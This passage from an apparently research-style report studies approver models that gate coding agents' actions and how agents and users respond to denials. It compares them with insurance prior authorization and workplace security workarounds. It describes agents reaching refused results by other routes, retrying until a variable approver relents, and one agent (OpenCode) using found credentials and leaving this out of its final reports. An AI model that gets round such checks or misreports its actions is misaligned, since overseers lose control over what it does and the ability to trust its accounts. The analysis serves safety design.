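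Sah and colleagues saw no gain on airline tasks, and the quality of their checks is a more likely reason than the scoring method, since all three studies used versions of the same benchmark. Their verifier was the same small model that had proposed the action, while the coded gates looked up the relevant facts. A good enough model can do this job well. Yu and colleagues found that a model-based verifier gave about the same success as fixed rules, though each run took 74% longer. But when a locally run model did the checking, the agent solved only 16% of airline tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the fixed rules.

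A simple calculation shows how accurate a gate's denials must be to raise task success. Let $q$ be the share of denials that are correct. Suppose that a correct denial stops an action that would have ruined the task, and that the agent then completes the task with probability $b$. Suppose also that a wrong denial lowers the chance of completing the task by $l$. The average change in success per denial is

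$$qb - (1-q)\,l$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{l}{b+l}$$

If the agent recovers from 20% of correct denials and a wrong denial lowers its chance of success by 50 percentage points, more than 71% of denials must be correct for them to help overall. For a more capable agent that recovers half the time and loses only 20 points, 29% is enough. A stricter approver usually has a lower share of correct denials, because the extra denials are more doubtful. Strict approvers therefore suit agents that recover well.

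The formula counts only completed tasks, so an approver below this threshold can still be worth having if the harm it prevents is serious enough. Some dangerous actions also don't stop the agent from completing its task. An agent that leaks a file while fixing a bug has still fixed the bug, so a test that scores only the bug fix wouldn't measure the benefit of an approver that stops the leak.

Gates do the most harm when legitimate work closely resembles what they are meant to stop. Yu and colleagues also ran their rules on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with no attack present. On banking tasks, the rules lowered completion from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the true effect could be zero. In the worst of the four groups of tasks, completion fell by 76 percentage points. The loss came almost entirely from tasks in which the agent has to act on a name, account or address it found by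 reading, such as paying the genuine bill that the banking rules blocked.

Attackers can also exploit caution. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) found that agents told to put caution first were more likely to abandon legitimate work after a false warning. The study tested the agents themselves, not a separate approver.

### Prior authorization in US health insurance

None of the agent studies involved real users, so they don't show how wrong denials affect people who have to wait for a decision or contest it. US health insurance provides evidence of those effects through a practice called prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for certain treatments.

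The best data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans offered within Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65. More than half of the people in Medicare now have one of these plans. The insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, so they can increase their profits by refusing care.

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health-policy research organization KFF found that insurers across the whole Medicare Advantage market fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

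Newer figures, for 2025, cover only the largest insurers and leave out prescription drugs. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), these insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. Those rates were 14% and 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes), and 18% and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance. The median decision took about a day. The differences from 2024 may not reflect a trend, because the two analyses cover different sets of insurers and requests.

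These reversal rates don't show how many denials were wrong. If the appealed denials in 2024 were typical of all denials, about 81% of denials were mistakes. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, only about 9% were mistakes (11.5% appealed × 80.7% reversed). Even a reversal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the original request, because the doctor may have supplied missing documents on appeal.

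The HHS Office of Inspector General, a federal watchdog, gives a more direct estimate in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its reviewers examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had added its own requirement, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others it said documents were missing when the patient's file already contained enough evidence.

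If the 13% rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied only about 1% of all requests that year, but that was still about 530,000 requests.

Errors may be much more common for some kinds of care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. Insurers denied an even larger share of requests for costlier care, refusing 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% for long-term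 care hospitals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*.

An insurer with a low denial rate can still impose a heavy burden if it requires many requests for approval. In 2024, Elevance Health denied 4.2% of requests and UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8%. But Elevance received about three requests per member and UnitedHealth about one, so both issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance's members and their doctors also had to make about three times as many requests.

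Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, reviewed far fewer requests per person, about two per 100 people in 2024. These were for a short list of services that had often been overused or were prone to misuse. It denied 22.9% of them, a much higher share than the private plans. In 2022, the latest year with comparable appeals data, it reversed only 28.7% of appealed denials. KFF notes that prior authorization for one of these services, non-emergency ambulance trips, saved Medicare about $650 million over four years.

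*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) weighed such savings against the burden for prescription drugs. Medicare randomly assigns many low-income people to a default drug plan, so the researchers could compare similar people whose plans did and didn't restrict a particular drug. A restriction reduced use of the drug by 26.8%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending and added about $10 in paperwork costs.

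The paperwork figure leaves out what patients lost by going without a drug. The researchers used patients' choices to estimate how much they valued the drugs, and concluded that the savings probably exceeded that value too. But what people with low incomes would pay for a drug may be a poor guide to how much it would help them. Some of the fall in use may also come from patients whose doctors never applied, and a denial rate doesn't count them. A strict approver could likewise do harm that its denial rate doesn't show, if people stop giving agents work that it might refuse.

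### Where the comparison fails

Evidence that insurers refuse too many requests is not evidence that AI approvers will, because an insurer keeps money when it refuses a request, while an approver model gains nothing. If anything, the companies that sell coding agents have an incentive to avoid refusals, since customers who meet too many may switch the approver off or choose another product.

A developer can often resolve a wrong denial in one sentence, by naming the branches the agent may delete, whereas a patient can't authorize the insurer to pay, and an appeal can take considerable time and effort. This limits the harm of a wrong denial while the developer is present, but not when the agent is working overnight or the organization has forbidden the action outright.

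The two gates protect against different harms. When an insurer wrongly approves a scan, the main loss is usually the price of the scan, but an approver that wrongly allows a deletion could destroy data that nobody can restore. The savings that Brot-Goldberg and colleagues measured come from many small refusals, whereas preventing a single disaster might justify a year of an approver's wrong denials.

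## What agents do after a denial

A denial stops one proposed action, but the agent keeps running and still has a task to finish. Whether the denial prevents harm therefore depends partly on what the agent does next.

### Five responses to a refusal

In the example of the developer who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", suppose the approver refuses to let the agent delete a batch of branches from the team's server. The agent could respond in five ways.

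| Response | In the branch example | Does the refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | The agent tells the developer that it left the branches in place | Yes |
| Ask the user | The agent asks which branches to delete | Yes, unless the developer consents |
| Find a safer path to a permitted result | The agent lists the branches that look unused | Yes |
| Repeat the request | The agent submits the same deletion again | Yes, if the approver gives the same answer |
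| Reach the refused result another way | The agent removes the same branches by other means | No |

Only the last response, a workaround, bypasses the approver's refusal. The agent deletes the branches even though neither the approver nor the developer agreed. The second route may never reach the approver, or the approver may treat it as a new request, with no record of having refused the same result a minute earlier.

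Repeating a request usually wastes time and money, but it can succeed if the approver's verdicts vary, as they did when Yang and colleagues repeated their tests of Claude Code. Suppose an approver misses a dangerous action 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that asks three times would get the action approved 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Real verdicts on the same action are probably correlated, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

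Repeating a denied request is legitimate when something relevant has changed. For example, Claude Code's approver blocks some deletions because it can't tell what the command would delete. According to Anthropic, the block clears if Claude resubmits the command with the exact path written out.

A workaround after a denial can look like ordinary problem-solving, which it would be after a technical fault. If a download fails because a server is down, a good agent tries another server. In auto mode, the agent receives a denial as a tool result, the same way it receives an error message. Anthropic described the intended behavior in similar terms in October 2026, writing that auto mode blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route".

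If an approver refuses to let an agent delete unused branches, the agent may list them instead, which gives the developer a new result to accept or ignore. It may also delete them another way, which produces the result the approver refused. A reviewer has to compare results to tell these responses apart, because the second deletion command may look nothing like the refused one, and the agent may sincerely describe either response as progress.

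### How often agents look for a way around

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, the reviewer denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings. They also report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

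Seven denials are too few to estimate a rate, since four out of seven is consistent with a true share anywhere from 18% to 90%. The snapshot also has no category for agents that repeated a request or found a workaround, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided that a path was safer. The company monitors for attempts to game the reviewer but has not published how often they occur.

Anthropic similarly reports that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user after a denial, but gives no rate. It also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Even if agents responded with a workaround in only 1% of those sessions, a company running 10,000 sessions at the same denial rate would have about ten with a workaround.

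*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) provides a more detailed count from outside the companies. Dhuri tested whether coding agents obey a one-page file of written rules, and registered the hypotheses and analysis code beforehand. The agents worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts switched off. Three of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also faced boundaries that Dhuri had built.

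A gate enforced three of these boundaries using a fixed list of forbidden requests, with no model involved. In one setup, a service refused the agent's request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's credential didn't work, and a destructive administrative command would have been a shortcut. In the third, someone had supposedly planted an instruction in material the agent would read.

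Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, or 5.6% (interval roughly 2% to 12%), and the gate blocked every attempt. OpenCode was the agent in all five steps. Claude Code and Codex made no attempts in 60 steps, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. In four of the five steps, OpenCode sent one forbidden request and sent no more after the gate blocked it. In the fifth, it sent seven.

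Only the first setup began with a refusal, so its 30 gated steps are the best evidence of how agents respond to one. In all 30, the agent stopped and reported the refusal, though in one it also tried the forbidden route. In the setup with the destructive command, agents asked a person for confirmation in 28 of 45 runs, including 15 runs without the gate.

These results are encouraging about two of the agents but are weak evidence about approver models. The gate worked perfectly because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance, but organizations use approvers for actions that nobody can list beforehand. The projects were also tiny, with about 100 lines of code in the main file, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

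The rules file made no measurable difference to the number of attempts, which was three without it and two with it, but it may have affected whether OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. OpenCode used the token in all five runs without the file. With the file, which prohibited agents from using any credential they had not been given, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block it once. Written instructions may therefore reduce workarounds, but a designer still needs a way to enforce them.

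An agent's own account isn't enough to classify its response to a denial. Dhuri's logs include nine runs in which OpenCode used credentials it had found, and in three of them its final message didn't mention this. The record of actions, which Dhuri used, is a better starting point for counting workarounds.

### What a useful denial contains

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller explanation helps agents recover from a denial. They wrote policies for simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their software checked every tool call against the policy before the call ran. In one condition, the agent learned only that a denied call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

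Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each attempted 278 tasks in each condition.

| | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions the agent later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Here, an agent recovers when it meets the missing requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and then carries out the action with permission. The increase in recoveries was statistically significant, but the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Agents also retried denied actions less, making about 1.4 blocked calls per denied action instead of 1.6.

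More than 90% of denied actions never went ahead in either condition. The policy ruled some of them out whatever the agent did, so this isn't necessarily a failure. With the advice, recoveries rose from 3 to 10 for the largest model but stayed at 5 for the smallest, which may not have been capable enough to use it.

An approver model's feedback might help agents less than the formal checker's did in this experiment, because a formal checker identifies exactly which rule failed, while a model can give a plausible but wrong reason. The experiment also added the rule and the hint together, so it can't show which one helped. This matters for auto mode, where most denials name the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but don't include a written explanation.

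*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found, across 23,056 runs, that attaching recovery advice to denials made agents much more likely to reach the refused result. For high-risk actions, removing the advice cut the rate at which they did so from 63% to 18%, or to zero when the software also kept a record of what it had refused.

After a fault, an agent needs advice on how to finish the task, but after a denial it needs advice on how to make the action acceptable or what to do instead. Sankar and colleagues' hints gave the second kind of advice. Their software checked whatever the agent tried next, so a bad hint could not get a forbidden call past the policy.

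For the branch deletion, a good denial might read:

> Your request to delete branches from the team's server is denied. The user asked to clean up old branches but did not name any or mention the server. You may not remove these branches by any method unless the user names them, but you may list them and ask which to delete.

The message names the result as well as the command, so the agent can't reasonably conclude that another command with the same result would be allowed. The agent can learn from the reason what is missing. The last sentence offers only steps the agent already has permission to take.

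A denial that names the refused result too broadly can block the user's task. In a case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. A denial that forbade "granting access" would have ruled out the read-only access too. The refused result was administrative control, and granting a narrower role would have been a safer way to do what the user wanted.

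A designer can also check a suggested next step before offering it. Sankar and colleagues examined 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the agent's request, such as the payment method for a refund. For 88 of them, their software found a change that kept the user's intent and provably satisfied the policy, typically in two milliseconds. They ran this search after the experiment, so nobody yet knows how agents would use the corrections. A system with an approver model could run each suggestion through the approver first and drop any that it would refuse, though the model's approval wouldn't prove that a step is acceptable.

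In November 2026, according to its changelog, Anthropic revised the message Claude reads after safeguards stop a helper agent. The new message directs Claude to retry with a narrower request or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself.

### Making the refusal last

Good wording can encourage an agent to respect a refusal but can't force it to. To enforce the refusal, the software has to record what the approver refused and check later actions against that record.

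If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. The instruction can be lost in a long session, because Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation exceeds what the model can read. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

The approver's own refusals may be even more likely to be missing from its input. Auto mode returns a denial to the agent as a tool result, and the classifier doesn't receive tool results. Unless Claude Code passes the denial along separately, the classifier would judge a second route to the same outcome without a record that it had refused the first.

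A more reliable design would record each refusal outside the conversation, including the refused result, where the refusal applies, and what would lift it. The software would then check every later action that changes something against this record, including actions that normally skip the approver. Otherwise, an agent could reach a refused result through an exempt action without anyone noticing, even if it only meant to solve the problem.

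Sankar and colleagues' software keeps its own journal of earlier events, which the agent can't edit, and never counts text in a tool's output as evidence that someone gave permission. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once.

If the software remembers a wrong denial, the mistake lasts for the whole session. A denial-biased approver makes more wrong denials, so the software should record each denial narrowly and make it easy to lift. "Do not delete these branches" still lets the agent upload its bug fix to the same server, whereas "do not change anything on the server" would not. If the developer names the branches to delete, the software should remove the refusal immediately.

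### When a person should take over

Repeated denials can mean that an agent is trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the approver lacks information about the organization's systems. Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually have the second cause. A person can often tell which it is, so both Claude Code and Codex limit how long an agent can continue without human involvement.

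Auto mode's limits are 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change them. Approvals don't reset the session total, so an agent can reach that limit even if its denials are spread out. Codex's limits are 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

A stricter approver reaches a session's denial limit much sooner, even when the agent does nothing wrong. At auto mode's measured wrong-denial rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only safe work would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 tool calls. With the strict filter deciding alone, the rate is 8.5%, and the agent would reach 20 denials after about 235 calls. A limit like the one in Codex, which counts denials among recent reviews, works better for long sessions. At 8.5%, fifty reviews would produce about four wrong denials on average, well below the limit of ten. An organization that makes its approver stricter should therefore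 reconsider the handover limit too, or people may end up answering most requests again.

Unattended runs are harder to handle because nobody is there to take over. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either denial limit, which Anthropic described as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few wrong denials from ending a long job, but gives a persistent agent more time to find another route. For high-stakes work, a compromise would be to let the agent continue inside its sandbox but refuse all further privileged actions until someone has reviewed the denials.

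*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a set of personal notes, reports that since September 22, 2026 auto mode "no longer retries an action the safety check declined", but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's changelog doesn't list this among that day's additions and changes, though it could be among the bug fixes, which are listed separately. The current documentation still describes both limits, as well as how a user can approve a blocked action so that Claude may try it again.

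The notes may be about a narrower case. A safety check separate from auto mode sometimes refuses to process the classifier's request. Claude Code then blocks the agent's action without a verdict and doesn't count the block toward either limit. Ending retries in that case wouldn't affect ordinary denials.

### Whether a stricter approver causes more workarounds

No published study has given the same agents the same tasks under approvers of different strictness and counted how often the agents still reached a result they had been refused. Sankar and colleagues varied the wording of denials but kept the policy fixed. Davidovich and colleagues varied how tightly they restricted agents, but they measured cost and task success, and the substitutes they saw agents build were permitted.

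Dhuri's experiment comes close to answering the question but doesn't settle it. Agents sent forbidden requests in 7 of 45 runs without a gate and in 5 of 90 runs with one. However, an error in the script that ran the experiment gave all the runs without a gate a different instruction file from the others. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be chance.

A stricter approver blocks more actions, which gives agents more occasions to look for alternatives, and training an agent against its approver could reward it for finding them. But a stricter approver is also more likely to refuse those alternatives, if it reviews them.

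A simple calculation shows how large the effect would have to be to matter. Let $m$ be the share of dangerous actions that the approver allows at first, and $x$ the share of denied dangerous actions whose result the agent reaches anyway. The share of dangerous results that occur is then

$$m + (1-m)\,x$$

If agents get around the same share of denials under both approvers, the stricter one lets fewer dangerous results occur. Anthropic's miss rates on real overeager actions are 17% for the full classifier and 6.6% for the strict filter. If agents get around 5% of denials, about 21% of the dangerous results still occur with the full classifier and 11% with the strict filter. The strict filter would lose this advantage only if agents got around about 16% of its denials, more than three times the 5% assumed for the full classifier. So workarounds could cancel the benefit of strictness only if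 strictness made agents much more likely to attempt them or to succeed.

This calculation leaves out wrong denials, when the agent looks for another way to do something harmless. The strict filter denies about 21 times as many safe actions as the full classifier does. Most of the alternatives would probably be harmless too, but some could be riskier than the original action, and all of them would make it harder to find attempts to get around correct denials in the logs.

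Testing the question on real work would take a lot of data. A researcher would need about 430 denials at each level of strictness to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in workarounds from 5% to 10% of denials. At the denial rate in OpenAI's snapshot, that would take more than 600,000 actions per level. A test with invented tasks could produce denials much faster, and researchers could use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous results, as Dhuri did.

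## How people get around a strict approver

After a denial, an agent has to find another route, but the person running it can usually switch the approver off. Suppose the developer in the running example did want the old branches deleted from the team's server, but the approver keeps refusing. The developer could name the branches, which should get the deletion approved. They could also run the command themselves, write a rule that allows such deletions, or restart the agent in bypass mode. Running the command affects only these branches, whereas bypass mode removes the check from everything the agent does afterwards. An approver that refuses too often can therefore protect less than a lenient one that people leave on.

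### What people do about permission prompts

The best figures on how users of coding agents get around checks concern permission prompts, which a person answers instead of a model. The experiment with paid testers suggested that people become less careful about approving prompts when they see many of them. Anthropic says this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of its prompts.

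Many users have also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules are almost as permissive as bypass mode. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, but it doesn't say whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of active users who gave the agent almost unlimited access is therefore either 48%, which is nearly everyone who wrote a rule, or about 24%.

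Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% is a better measure of habits, because the 62% includes people who did either only once and combines bypass mode, a drastic step, with a milder one. Some of the sessions that started in bypass mode may have been sensible, because it does little harm in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable.

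Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users, frustrated by approval prompts, switched to Full Access, while others wrote overly broad rules or approved commands they didn't fully understand. OpenAI hasn't published how many did each.

People who skip prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who is watching can notice an agent spending ten minutes on the wrong problem and interrupt it, but probably won't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

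### Whether denials drive users away

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how often users leave auto mode or Auto-review after a denial. OpenAI monitors how often users override its reviewer but doesn't give the rate. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode date from before auto mode became the default, so they can't show how users respond to it.

The available accounts come from satisfied customers. For *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto said that auto mode's occasional denials made sense to him and that he preferred it to bypass mode. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, Kai Zhou had started building an approver before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Engineers there hated answering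 prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous. These accounts show that some engineers want an approver and will tolerate its denials, but Anthropic had little reason to feature anyone who had given up on auto mode.

The same engineers sometimes leave auto mode because they want more control. Kunsman checks each action himself when the agent works on production systems, and Zhou does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. At the third company, Garner Health, Evan Magnussen told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A count of everyone who switches modes would include both people avoiding the approver and people who want a stricter check.

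A company could use its own logs to better measure whether denials lead people to get around the approver. It could count how many sessions with a denial switched to bypass mode or gained a broad rule within the next hour, and compare them with similar sessions without a denial. If reviewers also labeled each denial right or wrong, the company could see whether wrong denials lead to these changes more often than right ones.

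Until someone publishes such a study, the number of interruptions is a rough guide. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Anthropic's strict filter, working alone, would wrongly deny about 850 of 10,000 tool calls. The two numbers are similar, but a user can't clear a denial with one click. The agent would handle some denials itself, but a developer could easily find such an approver as annoying as the prompts it replaced.

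Auto-review denied 7 actions in the snapshot, and the agent stopped to ask the user after 3 of them. If a stricter reviewer denied ten times as many and the same share reached the user, the user would be interrupted 30 times, still 24 times fewer than with manual approval. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that users would tolerate a much stricter approver if most of the agent's work ran in a sandbox.

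### Why employees work around security

Research on how people respond to workplace security long predates AI approvers. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the personal benefits and drawbacks of complying, and that each will put only so much effort into security. Once that "budget" runs out, compliance falls.

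If the same is true of approvers, refusing a trivial action uses up patience that the user will need when the approver refuses something serious. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea, but not to determine how many refusals a person will accept.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger study, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. The table shows the main obstacles they said had driven them to workarounds. Each employee could mention several.

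| Obstacle | Employees who mentioned it | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked their work | 53 | 43 said they had to find another way |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 | 12 kept local copies of files because the network connection was poor |
| IT support or access setup was slow | 38 | 13 described people using a colleague's account |
| They had too many passwords to remember | 37 | They wrote passwords down |
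| Access didn't keep up with changes at work | 28 | They improvised, for example by letting a colleague into their email |

Employees who used these workarounds usually still cared about security, and 108 of the 118 said they took active steps to protect information. Kirlappos and colleagues call the result "shadow security", because employees replace the official protections with their own. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards. This was quicker than following the policy, but it wouldn't protect the files if the stick went missing before they were deleted. A developer who turns off the approver and watches the agent closely is doing something similar.

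Workarounds also spread from one employee to another. One employee described a way around the company's file restrictions as "the first trick that was taught to me". Managers strongly influenced what their teams did, but the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Eight employees felt that the company ignored the problems they reported, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a security measure is working.

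The table counts the participants who mentioned each problem, not how often it occurred. The participants were among the first 120 people to answer an invitation in a company newsletter. The table does not show that 43 of every 53 refusals lead to a workaround, because people are more likely to remember the refusals they did something about.

Two other papers support the general finding. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) adds little independent evidence because it apparently uses the same interviews with 118 people at a multinational company. *Comply or die is dead* analyzed interviews with 126 employees and found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules conflicted with productive work.

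### Wrong denials, delay and effort

An approver can remove some of these obstacles, since it answers requests much faster than an IT department and doesn't give the user another password to remember. Making it stricter hardly changes the delay or effort of each check, but it causes more wrong denials. The most relevant workplace evidence for a strict approver is therefore about people whom security stopped from doing legitimate work.

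Hospitals provide examples of both kinds of workaround. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues drew on interviews with 19 security and computing specialists and on interviews and observations of hundreds of medical workers. People used many of the workarounds to avoid delay or effort. One physician used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and estimated that logging back in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day. Staff elsewhere shared passwords or left computers logged in for the next person.

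Other workarounds began with a rule that didn't fit the situation. Doctors in training move to a new department every 30 days, and their access to records may move with them. If a colleague asks about a former patient, the system may block a record that the doctor has good reason to read. An approver would make the same kind of mistake if it relied on an old list of who was responsible for which project.

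A badly fitting rule can also lead people to do something more dangerous than what it was supposed to prevent. One hospital system wouldn't let clinicians end a session until they had ordered a blood thinner for certain patients, even if those patients were already taking one. Clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have been fatal if given, then logged out and logged back in to cancel it.

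Workarounds can make records unreliable too. At one city hospital, death certificates required a doctor's thumbprint, but the scanner could read only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate. Similarly, when employees borrow each other's accounts, the company's logs record their actions under the wrong name.

Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, so that a computer can check both against the doctor's order. An earlier study, *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), compared workarounds of this check with permitted overrides. The researchers observed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five and examined a month of override records from four. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes.

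Some causes amounted to a wrong denial. For example, a barcode might be torn, or the pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Other causes, such as a computer cart too large for the patient's room, made the check slow or awkward. A more accurate check would help with the tablets but not with the cart.

The system also let nurses override the check if they gave a reason, and they did so for 31,772 of 307,698 recorded doses (10.3%). Many of these overrides may have been justified, and the recorded reasons helped the researchers find out what was going wrong. Some nurses instead scanned a copy of a patient's barcode that they kept somewhere else. This workaround hides the problem from the organization, because it could leave a record of a successful check even if the drug went to the wrong patient.

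Such problems persisted long after that study. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes research at a Norwegian hospital. The researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications and saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations.

### Designing an override

An override is a permitted, recorded way for a person to go ahead despite a denial. It gives people an alternative to switching the approver off when it wrongly denies a request. To be useful, an override has to take less effort than a workaround and leave most of the approver's protection in place.

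The most important limit on an override is its scope. An override for the branch deletion should cover only the branches that the developer names. It should also work only once and expire soon, perhaps after half an hour, because someone else might start using one of the branches in the meantime. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) says that users who receive a permission prompt can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approving the whole session saves clicks, but it also covers later actions that the user hasn't seen, so approving once is safer after a denial.

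The person should also give a reason that someone else can check, such as "These three branches were merged in October, and their owners have finished with them." "Needed for work" is too vague because it would fit almost any request. The agent shouldn't be able to write the reason or activate the override. Otherwise, an overeager agent could approve its own request, or someone could use a prompt injection to make it do so.

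The software should record the denied action, the reason, who used the override and what happened next. OpenAI's logs already include approval decisions, users' prompts and the results of the agent's actions. Someone other than the person who used the override should then review it. This is separation of duties, except that the second person checks the action after it has run. The reviewer should look at the action before reading the reason, to avoid the priming that weakened nurses' double-checks.

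Hospitals have a similar arrangement for emergencies, often called "breaking the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. A doctor who normally can't open a patient's record may do so if waiting could harm the patient. The health-data standards organization HL7 (2025) says systems should log what a person does with emergency access, and that reports for follow-up are critical.

### Audits and penalties

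People who can override a denial without waiting for approval need a reason not to abuse the privilege. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to study this problem. In its model, employees start with basic access and can "escalate" to controlled information on their own authority. The company later audits some of these escalations and penalizes abuse.

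Companies often aim to give employees only the access they need, but approvals take so long that many relax the rules. Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash* cites a 2008 study of an investment bank in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they should. Claude Code users respond to similar friction by writing broad rules. Zhao and Johnson proposed escalation with audits after Johnson spent a month studying a large investment bank, and found that it could prevent employees from having either too much access or too little.

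A simplified calculation shows how the penalties work. Let $g$ be what an employee would gain by abusing an override, $a$ the chance of an audit, and $F$ the penalty. If an audit always detects abuse, then abuse doesn't pay when

$$aF > g$$

If the gain is worth $500 and the company audits 10% of overrides, the penalty has to be worth more than $5,000 to the employee.

A heavy penalty can also discourage honest use if auditors make mistakes. Let $b$ be the value of the override to an honest employee, $c$ the effort of using it, and $e$ the chance that an auditor wrongly judges an honest override to be abuse. Using it is worthwhile only when

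$$b > c + aeF$$

An organization can't rely on harsh penalties for unjustified overrides unless its auditors rarely fault honest ones. Suppose an override saves an employee $100 worth of time and takes $5 worth of effort, auditors check 10% of overrides, and the penalty is $6,000. If auditors wrongly fault 5% of the honest overrides they check, the expected penalty is $30, so an honest override is still worthwhile. If they wrongly fault 20%, the expected penalty is $120, and the employee would do better to leave the work undone or find a workaround that nobody audits.

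Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes. A developer who misreads which branches a command will delete doesn't expect to be at fault, so the threat of an audit won't stop them. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, since overrides may often come from people who are rushed and confident the approver is wrong. An override screen can help by listing what the action will change and asking the person to name it, as auto mode already requires for a force push.

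### When overrides become the normal route

Access limits protect very little if people override them all the time. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that let staff go beyond their normal access when they needed to. Staff did this too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative, that auditing it for misuse wasn't feasible.

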